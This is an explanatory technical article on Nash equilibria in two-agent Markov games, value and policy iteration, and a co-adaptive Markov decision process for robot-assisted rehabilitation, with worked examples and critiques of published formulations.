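# Existence and Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Two-Agent Markov Games with Shared States, and the Convergence of Policy Iteration

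## Markov games and Nash equilibrium

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several decision makers, called agents, who act in a shared environment. The environment is always in one of several states. At each step every agent chooses an action, and these actions together determine the agents' rewards and the probability of each possible next state. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists applications from pricing and advertising to fisheries. In artificial intelligence, the Markov game is the standard model of multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment.

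Sometimes the agents share a goal. For example, when a robot supports the arm of a patient who is relearning a movement, both adjust their behaviour, and the exercise goes well or badly for both. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis*, treat this as a game between Agent 0, the patient, and Agent 1, the robot. They look for conditions under which the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of behaviours where neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

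*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model for two players with opposed interests. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains that every step in Shapley's model carried some chance that play would end, which kept the expected total payoff finite without discounting.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

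A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process. It has finite sets of states and actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, its expected reward is r(s, a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy π is a fixed rule that gives the agent's action π(s) for each state s. A randomised policy instead gives a probability for each action. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that, with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even among policies that can use the agent's whole past.

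To compare policies one needs a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, supplies it by shrinking a reward for each step of delay. The value of state s under policy π is the expected discounted sum

V(s) = E[ r(step 0) + γ · r(step 1) + γ² · r(step 2) + … ], starting from s.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under Shapley's stopping rule, this discount is equivalent to play ending with probability 0.1 after each step, so play lasts ten steps on average.

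Nobody has to add up the infinite sum directly. The value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the state that comes next. In symbols this is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

There is one such equation per state, all of them linear, and together they have exactly one solution.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example with a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. The agent tries to step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the agent never leaves R. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy is "always go right". At M the Bellman equation is V(M) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V(M), because a failed step leaves the agent at M,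 with future rewards discounted by one step. So V(M) = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. The same calculation at L gives about 0.857, which is lower because the reward is at least one step further away.

For the best achievable value, written V⋆, the agent's own choice enters the equation as a maximum:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V⋆(s′) ].

This Bellman optimality equation also has exactly one solution. A greedy policy, which picks a maximising action in every state, attains it. The maximum makes the equation non-linear, so solving it takes an iterative method.

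### Value iteration and policy iteration

Value iteration improves a guess about the values and leaves the policy for last.

1. Begin with any guess V(s) for every state, for example 0.
2. For each state, work out r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every action a, using the current guess. The largest of these numbers becomes the new V(s).
3. Repeat step 2 until the numbers barely move, then read off the greedy policy.

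In the corridor the sweeps run as follows.

| Sweep | V(L) | V(M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.839 | 0.975 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.976 |

Each sweep carries the reward's effect on the guesses back by one cell. Because of discounting, it also cuts the largest remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses converge to V⋆ but generally never reach it exactly. The policy can be optimal much sooner. In the corridor, the greedy choice is already "right" in both cells after one sweep. In general, if a guess is within ε of V⋆ in every state, its greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the optimum, a bound given by Belomestny and colleagues. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 18ε.

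Policy iteration works on the policy itself.

1. Begin with any policy.
2. Evaluation: solve the linear Bellman equations to get the exact value of that policy in every state.
3. Improvement: in each state, switch to the action with the largest r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′). Keep the current action if it ties for the largest.
4. If no state's action changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

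Suppose the agent in the corridor begins with the worst policy, "always go left". It never reaches R, so both cells have value 0. At M, a step to the right is worth 0.8, so the agent switches to going right. At L, both actions are still worth 0 because M has value 0 under the old policy, so the agent keeps going left. The second evaluation gives V(M) = 0.976 and V(L) = 0. A step to the right from L is now worth about 0.70, so the agent switches there too. The third evaluation gives V(M) = 0.976 and V(L) = 0.857. No further switch improves these values, so the procedure stops.

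Policy iteration must eventually stop. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a problem with |S| states and |A| actions has at most |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies, and every round before the last yields a strictly better one, so no policy can repeat. The final policy is optimal because, when no change of action improves it, its value satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution. Ties may leave the agent with several optimal policies, but all of them have the same value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that exact evaluation can take a lot of computation, and that value iteration avoids it by combining evaluation and improvement into one update that takes little computation.

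### Adding a second agent

In a Markov game with two agents, both observe the state s, and then Agent 0 chooses an action a₀ while Agent 1 chooses a₁, neither seeing the other's choice first. Agent 0 receives r₀(s, a₀, a₁), Agent 1 receives r₁(s, a₀, a₁), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₀, a₁). Each agent has its own policy, π₀ or π₁. (In the rehabilitation model each agent sees only part of the state, which is a real complication. Here both see all of it.)

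Two fixed policies generate one stream of states and rewards, so the Bellman equation holds as in the single-agent case, with π₀(s) and π₁(s) in place of the single action. If the agents share a reward, one can put the values in a table whose entry V(i, j) is the value of Agent 0's i-th policy paired with Agent 1's j-th. This table gets large quickly. Even with ten states and two actions per state, each agent has 1,024 deterministic policies, so the table has over a million entries.

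How the two rewards relate matters more than anything else about the game.

- In a common-reward game r₀ = r₁, so whatever helps one agent helps the other equally.
- In a zero-sum game r₁ = −r₀. In matching pennies, for example, each agent shows heads or tails. Agent 0 wins 1 from Agent 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.
- General-sum games allow any rewards. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. In Garrido-Merchán's version two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing.

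In a common-reward game, a planner controlling both agents could treat the pair (a₀, a₁) as one action and use value iteration to find the best pair of policies. Garrido-Merchán notes that, although this reduction preserves the best attainable value, it does not give two separate agents a rule for reaching it. For instance, if two joint actions are both optimal and each agent picks its half from a different one, the result may be poor.

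### Best response and Nash equilibrium

If Agent 1's policy π₁ is fixed, Agent 0 can treat Agent 1 as part of the environment. Agent 0 then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₀, π₁(s)) and reward r₀(s, a₀, π₁(s)). If Agent 1 randomises, averaging the transition probabilities and reward over its actions also gives an ordinary Markov decision process.

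An optimal policy in this induced process is a best response to π₁. By the single-agent results above, there is always a deterministic best response that is optimal from every state, and Agent 0 can find one by value iteration or policy iteration. These results assume that π₁ is fixed. If Agent 1 revises its policy while Agent 0 is computing, the decision process that Agent 0 is solving changes.

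A pair (π₀, π₁) is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the other. Spelled out for Agent 0, the condition is

V₀(s; π₀, π₁) ≥ V₀(s; π₀′, π₁) for every state s and every alternative policy π₀′,

where V₀ is Agent 0's value. The same must hold for Agent 1 with the roles reversed. Garrido-Merchán puts it in terms of algorithms: at a Nash equilibrium each agent's policy iteration, run against the other agent's current policy, has stopped. The condition covers one agent's changes at a time. Both agents might do much better by changing together, and the pair would still be an equilibrium.

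The words "for every state" make this definition stronger than some others, which require only that no agent can gain on average over a given starting distribution. Barakat (2025) uses the weaker definition in *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL*. Deng and colleagues require the inequality in every state and call this a Markov perfect equilibrium.

A two-state example with a common reward shows that the weaker definition can accept a poor pair of policies. Play starts at a door, where only Agent 0 has a choice. Staying out gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Entering gives no reward and leads to a room, where only Agent 1 has a choice. There, a good action gives a reward of 10 and a bad one gives 0, and either ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose Agent 0's policy is to stay out and Agent 1's is the bad action. Starting from the door, neither agent can gain by changing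 policy alone, because Agent 0 would get 0 by entering and Agent 1 never acts. The pair therefore meets the weaker definition with a value of 1, although entering followed by the good action is worth 9. Starting from the room, Agent 1 gains 10 by switching, so the pair is not an equilibrium from every state. The only pair that is an equilibrium from every state is entering and the good action.

A middle way is to use a starting distribution that gives every state some positive probability. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) studies a wider class of games and shows that the set of equilibria is the same for every such distribution. In ordinary Markov games, this is because a player has a best response that is optimal from all states at once, so a policy that falls short in even one state also falls short in any average that includes that state. In the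 example, a one per cent chance of starting in the room is enough to rule out the bad pair.

### The matching game

The matching game is a common-reward game with one state and two actions, 0 and 1, for each agent. Both agents receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and 0 if their actions differ. They play again at every step, with γ = 0.9.

With only one state, a deterministic policy is one action repeated forever, and the value of a pair of policies is its reward per step times 10. The value table has four cells.

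| | Agent 1 plays 0 | Agent 1 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 0 plays 0** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 0 plays 1** | 0 | 20 |

Both matched pairs are equilibria. When both agents play 1, each gets 20. An agent that switches permanently gets 0, and one that switches for a single step and then returns gets 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. When both play 0, each gets 10, and the same deviations give 0 and 9. This second equilibrium is worse, but both agents must switch to reach the better one.

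A third equilibrium uses randomised policies. Let q be the probability that Agent 1 plays 1. Agent 0 then expects 2q per step from action 1 and 1 − q from action 0. These are equal when q = 1/3, so every policy of Agent 0 then earns 2/3 per step and is a best response. The game is symmetric, so if both agents play 1 with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing policy. The value is 10 × 2/3, about 6.7, which is less than either matched pair gives, because the agents choose different actions in four steps out of nine on average.

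The agents play the better action less often because 1/3 is the only probability at which the other agent is indifferent, and an agent that is not indifferent has no reason to randomise. This condition does not take into account what would be good for the pair. A small change in the probability breaks the indifference. If Agent 1 raises q to 0.34, Agent 0 earns 0.68 per step from action 1 and 0.66 from action 0, so its best response is always to play 1.

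The same threshold shows that there are no other equilibria. If q is above 1/3, the only best response is action 1, and the only best response to action 1 is also action 1, so both agents play 1. If q is below 1/3, the same reasoning leads to both agents playing 0. Repeating the game adds no equilibria as long as policies depend only on the state. Hansen and Nie (2025) point out in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that the equilibria of a one-shot game correspond to those of the single-state game that repeats it in every round.

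### Existence, uniqueness and convergence

For a single agent, an optimal policy exists, its value is unique, and policy iteration finds it. With two agents, there are three separate questions: whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether a given procedure reaches it.

Existence is the easiest property to establish. Barakat cites Arlington Fink's 1964 theorem that every discounted Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Those policies may have to be randomised. In matching pennies, for example, any pair of deterministic policies leaves one agent wanting to switch, so in equilibrium each agent chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

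Fink's theorem does not establish how many equilibria a game has. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that Markov games typically have several, whose payoffs may differ substantially. The matching game has three, with payoffs of 20, 10 and about 6.7, even though its agents have no conflict of interest.

Convergence depends on the procedure as well as the game, and a unique equilibrium does not guarantee it. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, yet agents that take turns switching to a deterministic best response never reach it. Starting from two heads, Agent 1 switches to tails, Agent 0 follows, Agent 1 switches back to heads, Agent 0 follows again, and the cycle repeats. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same procedure converges once each agent has had one turn, because defecting is the best response to either action. It also converges in the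 matching game, but the result depends on the starting actions. If both agents start with action 0, each finds that it would lose its entire payoff by switching, so they stop at a value of 10 when 20 was available.

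## A game with private and shared parts of the state

In the games described so far, both agents see the whole state, and either agent's action may affect any part of it. The co-adaptive Markov decision process is a common-reward game in which one part of the state belongs to Agent 0, another belongs to Agent 1, and both agents affect the rest. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Human Machine Co-adaption Interface via Cooperation Markov Decision Process System* as a model of robot-assisted rehabilitation, with the patient as Agent 0 and the robot as Agent 1. Su and colleagues later proved their convergence results for the same model.

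### Three parts of the state

A state is a triple (s₀, sₛ, s₁), where s₀ and s₁ are the private states of Agent 0 and Agent 1, and sₛ is the shared state. Once the agents have chosen their actions a₀ and a₁, the three parts move independently of one another:

- s₀ moves to s₀′ with probability P₀(s₀′ | s₀, a₀).
- sₛ moves to sₛ′ with probability Pₛ(sₛ′ | sₛ, a₀, a₁).
- s₁ moves to s₁′ with probability P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁).

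These rules limit what the game can model. Suppose a designer makes the patient's fatigue the private state s₀ and the position of the arm the shared state sₛ. A tired patient and a fresh one who choose the same action then move the arm in the same way, because fatigue affects the arm only through the choice of action. The robot also cannot make the patient less tired. To model either effect, the designer has to put fatigue into the shared state. If every part of the state is shared, the model is an ordinary common-reward Markov game in which both agents see the whole state.

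Both papers misprint this definition. Guo and colleagues repeat the formula for the robot's private state on the line for the shared state, so the shared state has no rule of its own. Su and colleagues corrected that line, but they use the patient's formula for all three parts when they combine them. The numerical examples in both papers have a separate matrix for each part, and the shared one depends on both actions, so the rules above are clearly the intended ones.

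### The joint transition matrix

Once the actions are fixed, the parts move independently, so the probability of a joint move is P₀ × Pₛ × P₁. The Kronecker product, written ⊗, arranges all such products in one matrix. It replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix, so two 2 by 2 matrices give a 4 by 4 matrix.

In the example of Guo and colleagues, each part of the state is either 0 or 1. If we ignore the shared state for now and both agents choose action 0, the private states move as follows, with numbers rounded to two decimals:

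| From | s₀ to 0 | s₀ to 1 | s₁ to 0 | s₁ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The Kronecker product P₀ ⊗ P₁ gives the movement of the pair (s₀, s₁).

| From | to (0,0) | to (0,1) | to (1,0) | to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| (0,1) | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| (1,0) | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
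| (1,1) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first entry, for instance, is 0.82 × 0.80, the chance that both private states stay at 0. With the shared state included, the joint matrix is P₀ ⊗ Pₛ ⊗ P₁, which is 8 by 8. (Su and colleagues define the total number of states as the sum of the three counts, which would be 6 here. The joint system has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and their own results list eight.)

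This formula holds for one fixed pair of actions. Each agent has two actions, so there are four pairs and four 8 by 8 matrices. Under a pair of policies, the actions vary from state to state, so each row of the transition matrix comes from the matrix for the actions chosen in that state. The resulting matrix is generally not a Kronecker product of three smaller ones.

### Rewards that multiply

The definition treats rewards in the same way: R = R₀ ⊗ Rₛ ⊗ R₁. The common reward at each step is therefore a product,

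r = r₀(s₀, a₀, s₀′) × rₛ(sₛ, a₀, a₁, sₛ′) × r₁(s₁, a₁, s₁′).

This is unusual. In the factored team models of *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011), for example, the total reward is a sum of local rewards. In Guo and colleagues' example, ⊗ can't be loose notation for a sum, because the expected rewards of the three parts add up to at least 0.29 in a single step whatever the agents do, and the value given for the optimal pair of policies is only 0.210. The product of the three averages about 0.0042 per step under that pair, which comes to about 0.21 in total at γ = 0.98, one of the two discount factors in the example.

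Multiplying the rewards favours balance among them. Three rewards of 0.5 have a product of 0.125, while rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of only 0.081, although their sum is higher. A designer may want this in rehabilitation, because an exercise has little value if the robot performs perfectly but the patient contributes almost nothing.

The product also makes the agents more dependent on each other than a sum does. Suppose there is no shared state, which the model allows, and play lasts two steps. At the start, each agent chooses to earn its private rewards early (3, then 1) or late (1, then 3). With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

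| | Rewards added | Rewards multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Both early | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| One early, one late | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Both late | 7.4 | 9.1 |

If the rewards add, "early" is better for each agent whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose it. If they multiply, each agent wants its high reward to coincide with the other's. Both matched pairs are then equilibria, and one is worse than the other, as in the matching game. This happens even though neither agent can affect the other's state.

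Su and colleagues assume that all rewards are positive, which they describe as a simplification. The assumption matters because the rewards are multiplied. Without it, the patient and the robot could gain by both doing badly, since two negative rewards have a positive product.

When the same research group moved to experiments with an ankle robot, it replaced the product with a weighted sum of tracking, comfort and effort terms (An, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Co-Adaptation for Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*). A high score on one term can then make up for a low score on another, and a therapist can shift the emphasis by changing the weights. Scaling a factor in a product would not shift the emphasis, because doubling one factor everywhere doubles every value and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

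### What each agent sees

Agent 0's policy has the form π₀(s₀, sₛ) and Agent 1's has the form π₁(s₁, sₛ). Each agent sees its own private state and the shared state, but not the other's private state. Both papers describe the states as observable by "either" agent, which could mean that each agent sees everything or that at least one agent sees each part. The numerical examples resolve this ambiguity, because each agent's policy in them depends only on its own private state and the shared state.

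Each part of the state has two values, so an agent can observe four combinations of its private state and the shared state. A policy assigns action 0 or 1 to each combination and can be written as four digits. For example, the robot's policy 1100 chooses action 1 when its private state is 0 and action 0 when its private state is 1, regardless of the shared state. Each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies, which gives 256 pairs. In Guo and colleagues' example, the best pair is 0000 for the patient and 1100 for the robot. If both agents saw all eight states, each would have 2⁸ = 256 policies, and there would be 65,536 pairs.

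The restricted table is still small enough to search completely, but it grows quickly as each part takes more values. With five values per part and two actions, each agent has 25 situations and about 33.6 million policies.

Changes in the shared state may reveal something about the other agent's private state. Suppose the robot follows policy 1100, the shared state is 0, and the patient chooses action 0. The shared state then stays at 0 with probability 0.58 if the robot chooses action 0, and with probability 0.18 if it chooses action 1. If the shared state stays at 0, the patient therefore has some evidence that the robot's private state was 1. A patient with a memory could use this evidence, but one whose policy depends only on the current s₀ and sₛ cannot.

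This makes a best response harder to define. Even with Agent 1's policy fixed, Agent 0 does not face an ordinary Markov decision process, because its best action may depend on s₁, which it cannot see. To avoid this problem, Su and colleagues assume in their convergence theorem that an agent's greedy action never depends on the other agent's private state.

### How the model differs from a decentralised decision process

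The most similar model is the decentralised Markov decision process, in which a team shares one reward and each agent sees only part of the state, but the agents' observations together determine all of it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied a version with independent transitions. The state has two parts, each agent's actions affect only its own part, and the joint transition probability is the product P₁ × P₂. In their running example, two robots try to meet on a grid without seeing each other. Each robot's next position depends only on its own position and move, so the robots are connected only by their common goal.

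*A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning* (2014) distinguishes two properties of such a process. Transitions are independent if neither agent can influence the other's transitions, and observations are independent if neither agent can observe the other's state. The co-adaptive model would have both properties without its shared state, but it has neither because each agent influences the shared state and the other observes it.

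This difference affects how much an agent needs to remember. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that, when transitions and observations are both independent, an agent can decide optimally using only its own current state and the time. Its observations give it no information about its partner, so its beliefs about the partner change only with time. In the co-adaptive model, the shared state does provide such information, as the robot's policy 1100 showed. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that an agent needs its whole sequence of observations even when the transitions are independent, if the observations are not. Limiting the agents to policies that use only the current s₀, sₛ and s₁ is therefore a real restriction, although it makes the problem much more manageable. In general decentralised processes, where policies may use the agents' whole histories, finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-complete,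 which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

There are also limits to what a shared state can capture. Goldman and Zilberstein describe a variant of the meeting problem with an obstacle that both robots can push. The obstacle's position could go into the shared state, but a robot's movement depends on whether the obstacle is in its way, and a private state cannot depend on the shared one. The robots' positions would therefore have to be shared too, leaving no private state.

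### From a gold bar to a rehabilitation robot

The model goes back to Mo, Xu and Fu (2020), in *The Convergence of a Cooperation Markov Decision Process System*. Their two agents each have a state, see both states, and act in turn. Each has its own value function, V₀ or V₁, and the pair tries to maximise a weighted "social value",

V = αV₀ + (1 − α)V₁, with α between 0 and 1.

Mo and colleagues illustrate the game with a couple who find a gold bar that takes two people to carry. The two have to get past a trap, pick up opposite ends of the bar and carry it home around some obstacles. They build the joint transition matrix and the joint reward matrix as tensor products (here, Kronecker products) of the two agents' separate matrices, so the construction multiplies the agents' rewards from the start. The example does not quite fit this construction. Only one person can be at the trap at a time,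 so whether one can step forward depends on where the other is standing. A product of two separate transition matrices cannot represent that, because it lets each person move regardless of where the other is.

Guo and colleagues replaced the two weighted values with one common reward and added a part of the state that both agents affect. They also made each agent's policy independent of the other's private state. They followed Goldman and Zilberstein in dividing the state into parts, though that earlier division has no part that both agents affect. Su and colleagues kept the definition almost unchanged and studied when the agents converge to an equilibrium and when that equilibrium is unique.

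### Why patients should rarely change policy

The model describes control at a high level. An action is a choice among ready-made controllers rather than a motor command, and the chosen controller handles the details of the movement. The states are also coarse. Guo and colleagues cite as a precedent the stroke scale of the US National Institutes of Health, which rates arm movement from 0 to 4. They expect doctors and engineers to choose the states, actions and rewards together.

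How much each agent can see depends on where the exercise takes place. In a hospital, equipment and supervision may make nearly all the information available to both agents, while at home much of it stays private. Sensors can make more of the state shared. For instance, if the robot can estimate the patient's emotional state from brain signals, that state no longer has to be private, and the problem becomes closer to one with a single agent.

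A new policy is a software change for the robot but closer to a new treatment for the patient. Guo and colleagues note that in medical applications experts often have to approve each new policy separately, so a learning algorithm cannot keep revising it freely. They also expect the patient to adapt more slowly than the robot. In their approach, the patient therefore changes an action only if the expected gain is large enough to pass a threshold. In the journal version, *Cooperative Markov Decision Process model for human–machine co-adaptation in robot-assisted rehabilitation* (2024), this cut the patient's switching frequency from 16.6% to 2% in a sample of 120,000 simulated cases. The simulations involved no patients, so these figures describe only the algorithm's behavior.

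### Experiments with robots

An and colleagues tested their ankle robot on 13 healthy people. Each participant placed a foot on a motorised pedal and pressed it according to a number from −2 to 2 on a screen. One program chose the number and another chose the robot's controller. The researchers had trained both programs in simulation, using a model of human responses based on the first participant.

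They compared a reward that emphasised effort with one that emphasised smooth, assisted movement, each with two sets of controllers. For the first participant, the mean squared tracking error was 308.8 and 4.6 under the effort reward, and 2.3 and 1.5 under the smoothness reward. The participant's own measured activity was 502 and 468 under the effort reward, and 419 and 461 under the smoothness reward. Activity was higher under the effort reward, as intended, but the gap between 468 and 461 is very small. Another participant reacted so much more strongly that they could not complete the exercise in one of the effort settings, which suggests that a response model built on one person does not transfer reliably to others.

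The printed reward formula adds the squared tracking error with a positive weight, although An and colleagues describe this term as a penalty. As written, the formula rewards the robot for straying from its path. The software presumably used the opposite sign, since the error was small in three of the four settings.

The study did not test the theory of the co-adaptive model. The programs had finished learning before anyone stepped on the pedal, so no two agents were revising their policies in response to each other. An and colleagues did not check whether the trained pair was a Nash equilibrium, or whether another starting point would have led to a different pair. Their agents also observed continuous quantities, including the torque the other side produced, instead of a finite private state and a finite shared state.

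The latest follow-up moves further from the original definition. *Dual-Agent Multiple-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for an upper-limb robot that helps a patient reach for a target. The patient chooses a direction along one axis and a large or small tolerance for error, while the robot chooses among eight combinations of step sizes. Both agents use the same state, made up of the current position and the target, and the reward is again a weighted sum. Li and colleagues compared their control methods only in simulation, where the simulated patient chose the wrong direction about 20% of the time with the large tolerance and 10% with the small one. Healthy volunteers also steered a simulated robot with a pressure sensor. Tests on the physical robot and trials with patients are still to come.

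## Why value iteration converges: discounting and irreducibility

When deriving values for the co-adaptive game, Guo et al. and Su et al. assume that its Markov chain, the random sequence of states that a fixed pair of policies produces, is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that every state can eventually lead to every other, and aperiodic means that the possible return times to a state are not all multiples of some whole number above 1. Neither property is necessary with a discount factor below 1, because the values then exist and value iteration finds them for any chain. The two properties matter for the long-run average reward and for how quickly the differences between the states' values settle.

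### Three maps and their fixed points

A sweep of value iteration maps one guess V about the values to another. Van Roy (2025), in *Value Iteration*, defines two such maps for a single agent, one for evaluating a policy and one for optimising. With two agents and a common reward, the optimising map has two versions, so there are three maps in all.

- The evaluation map keeps both policies fixed. The new V(s) is r(s, π₀(s), π₁(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π₀(s), π₁(s)) · V(s′).
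- Agent 0's optimality map keeps only π₁ fixed. The new V(s) is the maximum over a₀ of r(s, a₀, π₁(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a₀, π₁(s)) · V(s′). Agent 1 has a matching map for each policy of Agent 0.
- The joint optimality map takes the maximum over all pairs (a₀, a₁), as a planner who controls both agents would.

All three are contractions with factor γ. Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most d in any state. Under the evaluation map, the rewards cancel, and the new guesses differ by γ times an average of the old differences. That average lies between −d and d because each old difference does, so the new guesses differ by at most γd.

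For the optimality maps, the same argument shows that each action's score changes by at most γd when V replaces U. If action a has the highest score under U, its score under V is at least that maximum minus γd, and so is the maximum under V. Swapping U and V gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most γd. This holds whether a is one agent's action or a pair of actions.

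By Banach's theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point. Two fixed points at distance d would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d = 0. A fixed point exists because each sweep changes the guess by at most γ times the previous change, so the guesses converge. At γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps reduce any initial error at least a thousandfold. The remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change, or nine times at γ = 0.9.

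The joint map depends on the common reward, and when the agents' rewards differ, the corresponding map can fail to contract. In the co-adaptive game, the maximising actions may also depend on private states that an agent cannot see, so the joint map's fixed point can lie above every value that the agents' own policies can reach.

### One value per map, several equilibria

The matching game has a single state, so each map there acts on a single number.

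| Map | New V | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, both play 0 | 1 + 0.9V | 10 |
| Evaluation, both play 1 | 2 + 0.9V | 20 |
| Evaluation, actions differ | 0 + 0.9V | 0 |
| Agent 0's optimality map, Agent 1 plays 0 | max(1, 0) + 0.9V | 10 |
| Agent 0's optimality map, Agent 1 plays 1 | max(0, 2) + 0.9V | 20 |
| Joint optimality map | max(1, 0, 0, 2) + 0.9V | 20 |

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium when its value is the fixed point of both agents' optimality maps. Both agents playing 0 is an equilibrium with a value of 10, and both playing 1 is an equilibrium with a value of 20. Each map has only one fixed point, but Agent 0 has a different optimality map for every policy of Agent 1, and the contraction proof does not relate these maps to each other.

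Irreducibility does not guarantee a unique equilibrium either. The matching game has one state, so its chain is trivially irreducible and aperiodic, yet the game has both of these equilibria and a third in which each agent plays 1 with probability 1/3. The joint map does determine the value of the best equilibrium, which is 20 here.

### Values without irreducibility

For a fixed pair of policies, let P be the transition matrix, r the list of expected rewards and V the list of values, with one entry per state. The Bellman equation is then V = r + γPV. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

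V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

Poupart (2025) derives the inverse formula in a lecture on reinforcement learning. In the series, the entries of Pⁿr are the expected rewards n steps from now.

The inverse of I − γP exists for every transition matrix P when γ is below 1. If it did not, some non-zero list x would satisfy x = γPx. But each entry of Px is an average of entries of x, so the largest entry of γPx, in absolute value, is at most γ times the largest entry of x and therefore smaller than it, which means x and γPx cannot be equal.

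The first lemma of Su and colleagues is the same formula, with diag(PRᵀ) in place of r. The i-th diagonal entry of PRᵀ is the expected reward from state i, because it sums each transition probability from i times its reward. They assume an irreducible and aperiodic chain as well as a discount factor below 1, but the discount factor is enough. Their convergence proof assumes such a chain under all policies, but only to obtain this inverse, so the discount factor is enough there too.

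Mo and colleagues, whose model came first, proved convergence from discounting alone. Their opening example has five states. The first is absorbing, so the chain never leaves it and is not irreducible. Staying in that state earns 2 per step, so with their discount factor of 0.85 its value converges to 2/0.15, or about 13.3. The other four values also converge. The chain in the corridor with cells L, M and R was not irreducible either, because the agent never left R.

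### The long-run average reward

The formula fails at γ = 1 because I − P has no inverse. Any nonzero vector x whose entries are all equal satisfies Px = x, so (I − P)x = 0. The sum of rewards also usually has no finite limit. The standard replacement is the long-run average reward per step, called the gain and written g.

If the chain is irreducible, the long-run share of time it spends in each state does not depend on where it starts, so neither does the average g. If the chain is also aperiodic, the probability of being in a given state at step n converges to that state's share, so every row of Pⁿ approaches the same list of shares. Aperiodicity is not required for the average. For example, a chain that alternates between two states has no limiting probabilities, because its state at step n depends on where it started and whether n is even or odd, but it still spends half its time in each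 state.

The average is the same from every start if the chain is unichain, a weaker condition than irreducibility. A unichain chain has only one group of states that it can enter and never leave. Other states may lead into that group without being reachable from it. The five-state example of Mo and colleagues is unichain because every path ends in the absorbing state, so the average is 2 from every start.

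For γ close to 1, the discounted value of a unichain policy is approximately

V(s) ≈ g/(1 − γ) + h(s).

The term h(s), called the bias, is the total amount by which rewards from state s exceed or fall short of g per step before the effect of the starting state wears off. Only g/(1 − γ) grows as γ approaches 1. Guo and colleagues write that V(s) itself converges to g for every state, which cannot be right when g is positive, because V(s) grows without bound. Instead, (1 − γ)V(s) converges to g. Su and colleagues note that the values become unbounded and switch to the average reward.

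### Comparing policies by raising the discount factor

Su and colleagues want a single number V(i, j) to describe each pair of policies regardless of the starting state, because a therapist can rarely choose the state in which an exercise begins. They therefore call one pair better than another only if its lowest value over all starting states exceeds the other's highest. Few pairs meet this condition when the discount factor γ is low, so they suggest raising γ.

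To illustrate this, they randomly generated a game with eight states and computed the values of two pairs of policies, labeled A and B in the following table. The last column is the difference between the two pairs' average values over the eight states.

| γ | Values of A | Values of B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.334 to 0.441 | 0.283 to 0.432 | 0.021 |
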